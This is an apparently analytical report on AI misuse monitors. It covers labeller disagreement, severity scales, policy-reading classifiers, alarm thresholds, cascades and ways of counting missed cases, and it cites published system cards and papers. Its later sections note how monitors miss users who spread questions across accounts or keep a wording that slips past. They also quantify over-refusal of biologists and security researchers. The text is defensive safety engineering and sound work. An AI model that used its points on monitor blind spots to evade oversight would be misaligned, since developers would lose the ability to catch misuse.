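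People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher scores, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. These measured traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when combinations of traits were included, so a developer can't remove most disagreement just by changing the demographic mix of its labellers. Features of the prompts, such as danger to children, explained about 27%.

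In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harms, each of four annotators gave the highest ratings to categories of harm that matched their own experience of disability. The annotators agreed moderately well on whether a prompt was harmful (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63) but less well on severity (0.43 to 0.56). Krippendorff's alpha resembles kappa but also works for scales and for more than two raters.

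When annotators judged whether chatbots' replies were harmful or safe, kappa averaged only 0.31, and they disputed 143 of the 525 cases. Among the undisputed cases, 17.5% were harmful. A fifth rater settled the disputes, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe, which brought the overall harm rate to 23.6%. That rater's decisions could have put the overall rate anywhere from about 13%, if every disputed case were called safe, to 40%, if every one were called harmful.

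### Yes or no, or something finer

A yes-or-no label is quick to give and easy to act on, but it discards most of what the labeller thought. If a developer splits a 0–100 scale at 50, two labellers who score a message 49 and 51 have their scores turned into opposite labels, while scores of 51 and 100 become the same label. A monitor trained on these labels learns to put a worrying message in the same class as one that signals an imminent massacre.

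Li and colleagues' ratings show part of this loss. WildGuard, an openly available monitor, can give either a probability that a prompt is harmful or a yes-or-no label. When the human ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, WildGuard's probabilities differed from them by 0.36 on average, its yes-or-no labels by 0.40, and random guesses by 0.39. Some of the labels' extra error is unavoidable because a monitor that can answer only 0 or 1 can't match a rating of 0.5, which is also the objection to using such labels for borderline cases.

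Where a developer sets the cutoff on a harm scale affects how much disagreement it finds among labellers. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compared people's harm ratings of eight model releases, most disagreements were only one step apart, especially between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". A cutoff between these two levels turns many of these small differences into opposite labels, while a higher cutoff hides them. People can also disagree about severe harm. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) had 17 people rate replies on a five-point scale and found notable disagreement at the most severe end for one model, Pixtral 12B.

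A drawback of severity scales is that people and monitors have to make finer distinctions. The monitor that Ji and colleagues trained on their data was 93% accurate at separating safe from unsafe answers, but 85% accurate when it also had to give the severity level. It correctly identified 85% of moderate cases, but only 64% of severe ones and 47% of minor ones. A team that used these severity levels to decide what to read first would have given the wrong priority to more than a third of the severe cases.

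A single stakes score also mixes severity with likelihood. Two labellers might agree that a message has a tiny chance of leading to an outbreak, yet one scores it 9 because people could die and the other scores it 3 because an outbreak is unlikely. Scoring severity and likelihood separately would show that they agree about the message and differ only in how they combine the two estimates. It would also let a reviewer send a severe but unlikely case to a biologist and a likely attack on one person to someone who can act that day.

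The evidence that separate scores improve agreement is indirect. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 62% when they made one overall comparison of the answers. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) proposes a different split, with one label for a user's harmful intent and another for harmful content in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the model refuses, the intent label is positive and the content label is negative. The intent and uplift views treat these two facts very differently. Likelihood would still be harder to score than intent or content, because labellers rarely find out what a user did next.

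### A third class for disputed cases

A developer can also give disputed cases a separate label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* by Qwen (2025), Alibaba's language-model team, describes monitors that classify text as safe, unsafe or "controversial", which means that its harmfulness depends on context or on which policy applies. A service can treat controversial text as safe or unsafe, depending on how strict it wants to be, without retraining the monitor.

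The team didn't create this label by asking people where they disagreed. It divided the training data into two halves and trained two models on the first half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. This made one model stricter than the other. Both models then judged the second half, and examples on which they conflicted became controversial. The team repeated the process with the halves swapped. (The report contradicts itself about which mix of examples made a model stricter, though the method works either way.)

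The table compares the F1 scores of two otherwise similar versions of the monitor, one with a third class and one without. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number out of 100.

| Test set | No third class | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
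| WildGuard's test set | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |

On each set, one of the two settings beat the monitor with no third class, and the other did worse. This is good evidence that the test sets follow different policies, and that some of a monitor's apparent errors are disagreements about where to set the threshold. But Qwen's headline averages use whichever setting did better on each set. A developer would have to choose a setting in advance, and the wrong choice on Aegis would lower the score by more than 15 points.

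The "controversial" label also mixes different kinds of doubt. It could apply to a question about self-harm that reasonable people judge differently, or to a chemistry question that a specialist could easily settle. Because it comes from disagreement between models, it could miss cases where people disagree but the models agree. It is a reasonable basis for a second review, as long as the reviewer doesn't take it to mean "moderately dangerous".

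### Monitors that read the policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released two open models that, like Llama Guard, read a written policy along with the text to be judged. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models reason about how the policy applies and return a decision with their reasoning. A classifier trained only on labelled examples has to infer the policy from them.

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, an earlier, internal tool of this kind, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements about how a policy applies. OpenAI wanted the model to handle policies it hadn't seen before.

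The companion report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), gives accuracies of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller. GPT-5 Thinking, a more general model, scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because each test applied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score about 46%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't calculate the accuracy on each one.

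On the test set that Markov and colleagues published in 2022, both models had an F1 score of 82.9%, about the same as Safety Reasoner. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, especially on complex risks. In areas such as biology, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines. The written reasoning can misstate the policy, so developers should treat it with caution.

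Such a monitor moves much of the dispute from the labels to the wording of the policy. Here is how three possible rules would treat the three people who asked about the school's east entrance:

| Rule | Parent | Novelist | Teenager who wrote of revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag any question about getting into a school | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Flag it if earlier messages describe an attack on a school | No flag | Flag | No flag |
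| Flag it if the user has expressed a wish to hurt people there | No flag | Depends on whether a character's wish counts | Probably flag |

A monitor that applied the second rule perfectly would flag the novelist and miss the teenager. More labels wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the rule. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes the same effect in real data from PKU-SafeRLHF. When its researchers relabelled examples under a different policy, most of the labels that changed were for borderline answers that stated harm-related facts in a neutral tone. The new policy treated such facts as possible help with causing harm, so each label could be correct under its own policy.

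One advantage of this approach is that outsiders can argue about a sentence in a policy more easily than about a hundred thousand labels. They can do so only if the developer publishes the policy, and a detailed policy also shows attackers what to avoid. OpenAI still needed expert judgements to train Safety Reasoner and a set of labels it considered correct to test all these models.

### Settle the disagreement or keep it

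Berlin and Swanda of Cisco's AI Defense group argue for settling disagreements by writing more detailed rules. They replaced paragraph-long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with documents that explain how to handle specific edge cases. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. When models from different companies classify a conversation differently, the team looks for the gap in the document and has an AI system draft a correction for a person to approve.

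In a test on 392 conversations, three people using these documents disagreed about intent to commit non-violent crime in 30.1% of cases, while three language models disagreed in 8.4%. The gap was much smaller for harassment, at 4.3% and 3.8%. The people sometimes chose one category when several applied, or flagged alarming words without following the rule. For example, they flagged death threats with no identifiable target as harassment, although the harassment rule excludes them. Those labels may be mistaken, but a threat assessor would want to see the messages.

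The team also compared models on real ChatGPT conversations. In the best case, the rate at which two models disagreed about whether a user intended harassment fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations with the long document. For OpenAI's smaller policy-reading model, the rate fell from 15.3 to 2.8.

These reductions are impressive, but they have the same weakness as the 98.4% in the earlier example. If only one conversation in 1,000 counted as harassment, 0.4 disagreements per 1,000 would still be a lot. The documents also reduce disagreement by excluding difficult material such as fiction without a real target and dual-use security questions. A developer could get perfect agreement by excluding everything. But for severe misuse, dual-use questions are often the ones that most need a careful decision.

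Some disagreement remained even with the long documents. In most of the remaining cases that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, each model cited a different part of the same document, and a human could decide between them only by judging how suspicious to be of the user. The team had tried to specify this with levels such as "high" and "moderate" caution, but the models interpreted the levels differently. In Bayesian terms, the labellers started with different estimates of how common attackers are. A developer could write a number for this into the policy if it knew how common attackers are.

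Li and colleagues would keep disagreement between raters as information. Their models predicted a rater's scores much better when given examples of that person's earlier ratings, so the differences were not just random noise. Modelling individual raters is useful for services that adapt to their users' sensitivities, but less useful for labelling misuse, because a developer can't let someone who plans to poison people decide what counts as harmful.

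A better reason to keep disagreement about high-stakes exchanges is that the minority may know more. If four crowd workers see an ordinary chemistry question and one chemist sees the step that usually defeats amateurs, a majority vote discards the only informed opinion. But some disagreement comes from tired or careless labellers, such as the 19 raters removed from DICES. A developer that records that 30% of labellers chose "high-stakes" also still has to decide whether to block the answer or call the police.

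The two approaches suit different disputes. If labellers agree about what a user is doing but not about whether fiction counts, the policy staff should decide and record the decision. If they disagree about whether the user is serious, stricter wording can make their labels match without making them more accurate, so the developer should record the doubt and look for more evidence. To tell these cases apart, the developer would need to store each labeller's scores and reasons alongside the final label, because the scores can't be recovered from a yes or no.

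## Where to set the alarm between false flags and missed cases

Even with good labels, a monitor only produces a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold above which to act. Lowering the threshold catches more of the serious exchanges but also flags more of the harmless ones. The best choice depends on how rare serious exchanges are and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Ten million exchanges a day

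Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are truly serious. (Both figures are invented.) Its monitor performs like the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested at a strict threshold, with a recall of 43% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 43 of the 100 serious exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 100,000. Its precision is therefore

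$$\frac{43}{43 + 99{,}999} \approx 0.04\%$$

Only about one flag in 2,300 is correct. If each flag took five minutes to review, the company would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days to check one day's flags. They would still not see the 57 serious exchanges that the monitor missed.

Better recall would barely improve precision. A monitor that caught all 100 serious exchanges but still flagged 1% of the harmless ones would have a precision of 0.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01%, with recall still at 43%, would leave about 1,000 false flags and raise precision to about 4%.

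The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen described this problem in 1955. They pointed out that a psychological test can be better than chance and still make more mistakes than assuming that nobody has the condition. The monitor in the example makes about 1,000 times as many mistakes as treating every exchange as harmless would.

In 2000 Stefan Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that detects intruders in computer networks. In his example, 2 in every 100,000 log records came from an attack. Even a detector that caught every such record would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. The monitor in the present example has a false positive rate a thousand times higher, and what it is meant to detect is rarer.

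### Adding a second check

The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a second monitor rechecks everything the first one flags. Suppose the second monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second keeps about 39 of the 43 serious exchanges and about 1,000 of the 100,000 false flags. Precision rises to 3.7%, and 11 reviewers are enough to read a day's flags.

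The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before any check, the odds that an exchange is serious are 1 to 99,999. A flag from the first monitor multiplies them by 43, because the monitor flags serious exchanges 43 times as often as harmless ones (43% against 1%). A flag from the second multiplies them by 90:

$$\frac{1}{99{,}999} \times 43 \times 90 \approx 0.039$$

Odds of 0.039 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3.7%. A third independent check as good as the second would bring it to about 78%.

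Real checks do worse because they make some of the same mistakes. A probe, a language model and a tired reviewer may all flag a novelist's scene about a school shooting for the same reason. If the second monitor still flags only 1% of all harmless exchanges but 10% of those the first monitor wrongly flagged, it passes on 10,000 false flags instead of 1,000, and precision falls from 3.7% to about 0.4%. A developer that tests the two monitors separately won't see this, so it has to test the second on exchanges the first wrongly flagged.

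Training can lead two monitors to make the same errors. A probe tested in *Constitutional Classifiers++* was trained on another classifier's scores for the training exchanges, so it could have inherited that classifier's misjudgements. The two kinds of monitor still made fairly different errors, but the researchers measured this on attempts to extract harmful information. The result is weak evidence about whether both would raise the same false alarms on a chemist's ordinary questions.

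A second check also can't recover the 57 cases that the first one missed, because it never receives them. To catch more of them, the developer has to lower the first check's threshold, which sends more exchanges to the second. Suppose a looser first check catches 80 of the 100 serious exchanges and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. The second check then has to process 2 million exchanges a day. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it flags 72 serious exchanges and about 20,000 harmless ones.

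### When it is worth acting

Choosing between these designs requires a view of how bad each kind of mistake is. Let $p$ be the probability that an exchange will lead to serious harm unless the developer acts, given everything the developer knows. Let $C$ be the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a miss. Acting costs $(1-p)C$ on average, because the action is a mistake only if the exchange was harmless. Not acting costs $pM$ on average. The developer should act when

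$$pM > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+M}$$

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability of misuse exceeds about 0.01%. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%. The first monitor's flags are right 0.04% of the time, so a flag justifies action in the first case but not in the second.

The next table shows the total losses for one day if the service blocks every exchange that its last check flags. It counts each false alarm as one unit and excludes computing expenses.

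| Design | False blocks | Missed cases | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| First check alone | 100,000 | 57 | 105,700 | 670,000 |
| Strict first check, then the second | 1,000 | 61 | 7,100 | 611,000 |
| Loose first check, then the second | 20,000 | 28 | 22,800 | 300,000 |

When a miss is weighted at 100, the first check alone is ten times worse than having no monitor, and the strict cascade is the best design. The loose cascade is best in the other column, because it overtakes the strict one once a miss is roughly 580 times as bad as a false alarm. People who agree on every fact about the monitors can therefore still disagree about the threshold if they assign different values to $M$ and $C$.

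The rule assumes that acting prevents the whole harm. If acting would prevent only part of the harm, $M$ should include only that part. Blocking an answer that is available in any library prevents very little harm, so the developer should be more certain before blocking it.

The rule also needs a probability, and a monitor's score usually isn't one. McKenzie and colleagues trained and tested on data in which about half of the exchanges were high-stakes. Suppose that 99% of the exchanges a probe scores at 0.99 in such a balanced set are high-stakes, which is odds of 99 to 1. On the service in the example, the starting odds are 1 to 99,999 instead of even, so the odds for an exchange with that score fall to 99 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.1%. A developer who took the score literally would overestimate the probability about a thousandfold. The scores also need a further correction, because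 McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated even on their own data.

### A separate threshold for each action

A developer can respond to a flag in several ways, some of which harm a wrongly flagged user far more than others. The ratios in this table are again invented.

| Action | What a false alarm costs | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds |
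|---|---|---|---|
| Another machine check | A little computing time | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Blocking the answer | A lost answer | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Banning the user | A lost account and the work in it | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Referral to the police | A possible police visit | 100 | 1% |

The base rate in the example is 0.001%, which already exceeds the first threshold. This is the argument for running a probe, which takes very little compute, on all traffic, including exchanges that nobody has reason to suspect. One flag raises the probability to 0.04%, enough to block the answer but not to ban the user. Flags from both monitors raise it to 3.7%, which is above all four thresholds.

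If the company followed that last result literally, it would report about 1,000 harmless people to the police every day. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to reject one of the inputs. They may believe that a mistaken referral is more than one twenty-sixth as bad as a missed case, in which case a 3.7% probability is too low to justify a referral, or that the police could prevent only a small part of the harm.

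They could also object that the rule compares acting with doing nothing, when the developer could find out more first. This is the best of the three objections. A person can read the conversation in a few minutes, which is a tiny burden compared with a mistaken police visit, so a developer should almost never make a referral based on machine checks alone.

OpenAI described a graded system of this kind in its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. Automated monitors block unsafe biological content on their own, but human experts on biological threats help decide whom to ban.

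According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had added a milder step by September 2026: it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Weighing false flags against missed cases supports this step, because a suspicious history raises the probability of harm before the user types anything new. But a mistaken flag also leads to more refusals of the user's later questions, and the developer should count those refusals as part of the harm from the first mistake.

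### Anthropic's classifiers

The developers that publish error rates measure different things, which makes their systems hard to compare. Anthropic's figures are the closest to live use. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company first tested a prototype designed mainly for robustness, which refused far too much for ordinary service. In an automated test, the improved version refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It also raised the refusal rate for users by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. On the service in the example, that would mean 38,000 extra refusals a day.

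*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a month-long trial of the successor system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A probe screened every exchange and passed about 5.5% to a separate classifier. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. At 10 million exchanges a day, the classifier would check 550,000 and the system would refuse 5,000.

The 0.05% is a flag rate, which counts both correct and mistaken refusals. When serious cases are as rare as in the example, it nearly equals the false-positive rate. At most 100 of the 5,000 refusals could involve a serious exchange, so at least 98% would fall on people who posed no serious danger. Some of those people would still have broken Anthropic's rules, perhaps out of curiosity or to test the system, so the company might count many more than 100 refusals as correct.

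The paper contrasts the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, which overstates the improvement for users. In the paper's own comparison of four systems, the previous generation of classifiers has a refusal rate of 0.073%, and two intermediate designs have rates of 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly lower than the final system's.

The final system, however, needs only 3.5% of the previous generation's computing overhead. If that generation added about as much to the compute needed to run the model as the 2025 classifiers did (23.7%), the final system adds less than 1%. In the last design without a probe, a small language model read all the traffic and passed on only a tenth of it, but used about 77% of the system's compute. Replacing that model with a probe removed most of this computation.

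The evidence on missed cases is weaker. Anthropic's paid testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with five in 569,000 on the previous design. The earlier rate would have produced about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be luck. Both systems resist attack well, but the figures don't show that the newer one misses less. They also don't measure its recall on live traffic, where most dangerous requests may look nothing like a professional tester's.

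Part of the system's design deals with a source of false alarms that tests on finished conversations would miss. The monitor scores an answer token by token while the model writes it, and one high score can stop the answer. A long, harmless answer thus gives the monitor hundreds of chances to make a mistake. During training, Anthropic therefore averaged the probe's raw scores $z$ over the last 16 tokens:

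$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose one alarming word scores 20 and the 15 tokens before it score −4 each. The word alone would give a probability of harm of almost 100%, but the average score is −2.5, which corresponds to about 8%. A passage that is dangerous throughout keeps a high average. In live use, the system uses a running average, which needs less memory. It also combines the probe's score with the second classifier's, giving them nearly equal weight, so a low score from the second classifier can offset a high one from the probe.

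### Google's explicit weights

Google is unusual in having published the weights it used to set its thresholds. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, its researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted sum of its error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks. The overall score they used to compare monitors gave false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of only 2.

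At first sight, Google appears to treat a false alarm as ten times worse than a miss. But these weights apply to rates, and there are vastly more harmless exchanges than attacks. If $b$ is the base rate, the average cost per exchange is

$$(1-b) \times \text{FPR} \times C \;+\; b \times \text{FNR} \times M$$

where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR the share of attacks that the monitor misses. Weights of 50 and 5 give the same best threshold as this formula when $(1-b)C$ is ten times $bM$. With the base rate in the example, 1 in 100,000, that happens when $M$ is about 10,000 times $C$. Google hasn't stated the base rate it had in mind, but on this reading its weights treat a miss as far worse than a false alarm.

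An earlier version of the study gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, which on the same assumptions values a miss at 2,000 false alarms. The researchers raised the weight because the probes were missing too many attacks. The paper gives results under both weightings for the probe they selected for further tests, so readers can see the effect of the change.

| Error | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
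|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Harmless longer security conversations wrongly flagged | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Short attack requests missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |

Putting more weight on misses halved the share of short attacks the probe missed, but it more than tripled the false alarms on short prompts of both kinds. The table reports results on test sets, which include some ordinary prompts from real users. It doesn't show how the probes perform in Google's products, where the mix of requests is different.

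In Google's cascade, unlike Anthropic's, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges the cases in between. In the best version, the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Flash (an appendix gives about 3%). The two together cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made fewer weighted errors, although the margins of error overlap. Sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, because Flash overruled the probe on cases the probe had judged correctly. This design saves computation on the clearest attacks, but if a harmless question gets a very high probe score, Flash never reviews it.

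### OpenAI's biological monitor

The first stage of OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent is a fast classifier that checks only whether content is related to biology. If it is, the classifier sends it to a reasoning model. That model assigns the content to a category from a written list of biological threats, if one fits, and determines whether the user may see it.

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
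|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous or strongly dual-use content from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

These precision figures are much higher than the 0.04% in the example, but they measure performance on easier tasks. The first stage looks for biology, which is common, so even a moderately accurate classifier can be right most of the time. OpenAI tested the second stage on a set of difficult cases, including some that an earlier version had missed. The set was probably far richer in dangerous content than live traffic, which inflates precision, while the difficulty of the cases lowers both figures.

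Multiplying the two recalls gives an unreliable estimate that the cascade catches about 80% of dangerous content. The estimate assumes that the difficult cases were typical and that the topic classifier missed dangerous biology at the same rate as other biology, and neither is likely. In the system card, OpenAI says it set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology and acknowledges that favouring recall will "sometimes accidentally prevent safe uses of the product".

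OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Both can improve when the model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas moving a threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. But OpenAI ran these tests without Astra's separate safeguards, so the results are evidence about the model's own refusals, not about how often a monitor blocks an answer that Astra would otherwise give.

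### Biologists and security researchers

Some users can face a much higher false positive rate than the average across a service. Suppose biologists and security researchers send 1% of a service's traffic and trigger all of its false alarms. A false positive rate of 0.05% across the whole service is then 5% for these users and zero for everyone else.

Google's tests suggest that false alarms are this uneven. Its test set included harmless security questions, such as requests to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax happened or to check code for weaknesses. The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of them, about ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%, and a smaller version, Flash Lite, flagged 25.5%. Even at 6.7%, a security researcher who asked ten such questions would have an even chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were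 independent. Google's researchers regard occasional false alarms of this kind as acceptable, and the low weight of 2 reflects that.

Anthropic found a similar problem in biology and chemistry. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* stopped attacks nearly as well as a classifier that uses much more compute when both refused the same share of general chats, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. A developer that set its threshold using only general chats would not see these extra flags. Anthropic's constitution permits subjects such as the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. That should help a student more than a working toxicologist, whose questions are closer to the forbidden subjects.

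The Astra system card gives an indirect measure of how often the model refuses biologists' questions. OpenAI tested Astra on 156 questions about failed experiments. Scientists with doctorates based the questions on procedures from their own laboratories. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. It refused about 15% of the questions if the adjustment counts refusals as correct, or about 24% if the adjustment excludes them. Either rate would be a serious nuisance to a laboratory that used the model every day, but the questions covered virology and genetic engineering, so OpenAI may have intended some of the refusals.

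The monitor can block a legitimate researcher even when it applies OpenAI's policy correctly. OpenAI's category of high-risk dual-use biology covers any help that meaningfully improves someone's ability to design, modify or grow a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledges that the category can include work on vaccines and other treatments. If a vaccine developer asks for detailed help with a virus and the monitor blocks the answer, the test counts the block as correct. The precision of 64.7% therefore measures how often the monitor's blocks fit the policy, and the share of blocked users who meant harm could be much smaller.

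OpenAI's remedy is trusted access for vetted researchers. Vetting lowers $p$ for these users, and a block harms them more than it harms most people, so the cost rule justifies a higher threshold for them.

All these figures come from tests, and they don't measure how much harm false flags cause. A scientist may spend a minute rephrasing one blocked question. But a laboratory that meets refusals every day may switch to a model with weaker safeguards, and the developer would then lose a customer and no longer be able to monitor the laboratory's traffic.

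### The case for a low threshold

The main reason to set the alarm low is that the worst harms are large and permanent, and uncertainty about their size strengthens the argument. Suppose a developer thinks that a miss is equally likely to be 1,000 or 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The rule uses the average, 50,500, which gives a threshold of 0.002%. That is much closer to the worse case's threshold (0.001%) than to the milder case's (0.1%). A developer that can't rule out a catastrophe should therefore act on weaker evidence than its best guess about the harm would suggest.

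This argument is strongest for actions that the user never notices. A second automatic check takes so little compute that false alarms hardly matter, and an exchange that the first check lets through gets no other automatic check before the user has the answer. The decision to block depends on how many of the extra flags are serious cases. In the example, loosening the first check catches 37 more serious exchanges but also flags about 1.9 million more harmless ones, so only about 0.002% of the extra flags are correct. That is enough to justify a second check at the ratios in the earlier table, but not enough to justify blocking those answers outright.

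Two findings would weaken the case for accepting more false alarms. Tests of uplift might show that the blocked answers add little to what users could find elsewhere, which would lower $M$. Or the monitor might miss the same cleverly worded requests at any workable threshold. The extra flags would then contain almost no serious cases and would not improve safety.

### The case for a high threshold

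People who want fewer alarms can point out that false alarms fall on the users who do the most to prevent attacks and epidemics. If blocking these users delays a vaccine or leaves a security flaw open, the harm from a false alarm, $C$, is also large and uncertain, and the averaging argument applies to it as well. Reviewers who dismiss thousands of flags for each correct one are also likely to become careless and miss real cases, which lowers the recall of the whole system even if its automated parts work perfectly.

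A high threshold may also miss less than it seems to, because a weapons project takes more than one question. OpenAI studied how someone might produce a biological weapon and concluded that the person would have to question the model for weeks or months. If a monitor has a 43% chance of catching each dangerous exchange, independent of the others, the chance that it misses ten in a row is about 0.4%. A developer could keep a high threshold for single exchanges and rely on reviews of whole accounts to catch persistent users.

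This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes independence. A user whose way of writing gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again, and a careful user may spread the questions over several accounts. The argument also fails for someone who asks one practical question on the morning of an attack. It suits biological weapons much better than school shootings, which is another reason to set separate thresholds for different harms.

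Developers could test the argument by taking accounts that their investigators have confirmed as dangerous and counting how many a strict monitor would have flagged at least once, and how early. If it flagged nearly all of them in the first few days, developers could raise the threshold for blocking and avoid blocking many researchers. If it flagged some of the accounts repeatedly and the others never, the strict threshold would be much more dangerous than it appears from the 0.4% figure. The false positive rate for users with a verified profession would also be useful. Developers with trusted-access programmes already know who many of these users are, so they could find out how often their monitors would have blocked them.

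## How missed cases can be found and counted

A developer can estimate a monitor's precision by reading what it flags. Recall is much harder to estimate in live use, because staff seldom read what the monitor doesn't flag. Later events reveal few missed cases, since most people who talk about an attack never carry one out. Developers' published recall figures therefore come mostly from test sets, where every example is already labelled.

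On social media, other users can see and report a post that a monitor missed. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites Facebook's own count of about 155,000 actions that followed such reports in the EU in the second half of 2025. A conversation with a chatbot is usually private, so only the user could report it.

This makes an absence of known cases hard to interpret. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, only one case in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and it concerned distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). The models' safeguards may have kept attackers away, few attackers may have tried such new models, or the monitors may have missed the attackers who did.

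### Reading a random sample

In the earlier example, a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are serious. The first monitor alone catches 43, which leaves 57 among about 9.9 million unflagged exchanges. If reviewers read 10,000 of these at random, their chance of finding at least one miss is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{57}{9{,}900{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 6\%$$

They will probably find nothing, and that result would tell them very little. If a sample of $n$ exchanges contains no misses, the true miss rate $r$ could still be as high as the value at which an empty sample has a 5% chance:

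$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With a sample of 10,000 exchanges, the developer can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 3 in 10,000, so there could be nearly 3,000 missed cases. As far as the developer can tell, the monitor's recall could then be as low as 1.4%, although its actual recall is 43%.

Reviewers would have to read about 520,000 unflagged exchanges to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. To estimate the number of misses to within about 20%, they would need to find about 100 of them, which would mean reading some 17 million exchanges. At five minutes each, that would take more than 180,000 working days.

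A language model could read the sample instead, but it would miss some cases too. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 17,000 false alarms in a sample with only 100 real cases.

### Looking just below the threshold

Misses are probably more common among exchanges that scored just below the alarm threshold. Suppose 30 of the 57 misses are among the 100,000 unflagged exchanges with the highest scores. A random sample of 10,000 of those exchanges would contain three misses on average, and reviewers would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one. The developer could then estimate how many more cases it would catch by lowering the threshold slightly.

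It would learn nothing about the other 27, which probably include the most innocent-looking messages, such as the question about the school's east entrance. The developer can sample the lower scores too, and weight each miss by how unlikely it was to enter the sample. If $\pi_i$ is the chance that the sample included miss $i$, the estimated total is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Reviewers read one in 10 exchanges in the high-scoring group, so each miss they find there counts as 10. If they read one in 1,000 of the rest, each miss they find there counts as 1,000. The estimate is correct on average, but it would be far too low on most days and far too high on a day when reviewers found one low-scoring miss.

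### Planted cases and expert testers

A developer can plant its own cases instead of searching for missed ones. If it adds 200 invented dangerous conversations to the traffic and the monitor flags 86, recall on those conversations is 43%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The test can measure the whole pipeline, including reviewers, if they don't know which cases are planted. But reviewers who regularly see planted cases may stay more alert than they would if serious cases were as rare as usual.

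Realistic cases are hard to write. Staff may write threats more explicit than a real attacker's, and they can't plant a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of. Conversations from confirmed attackers would be better material, but few exist, and they all come from people who were eventually noticed.

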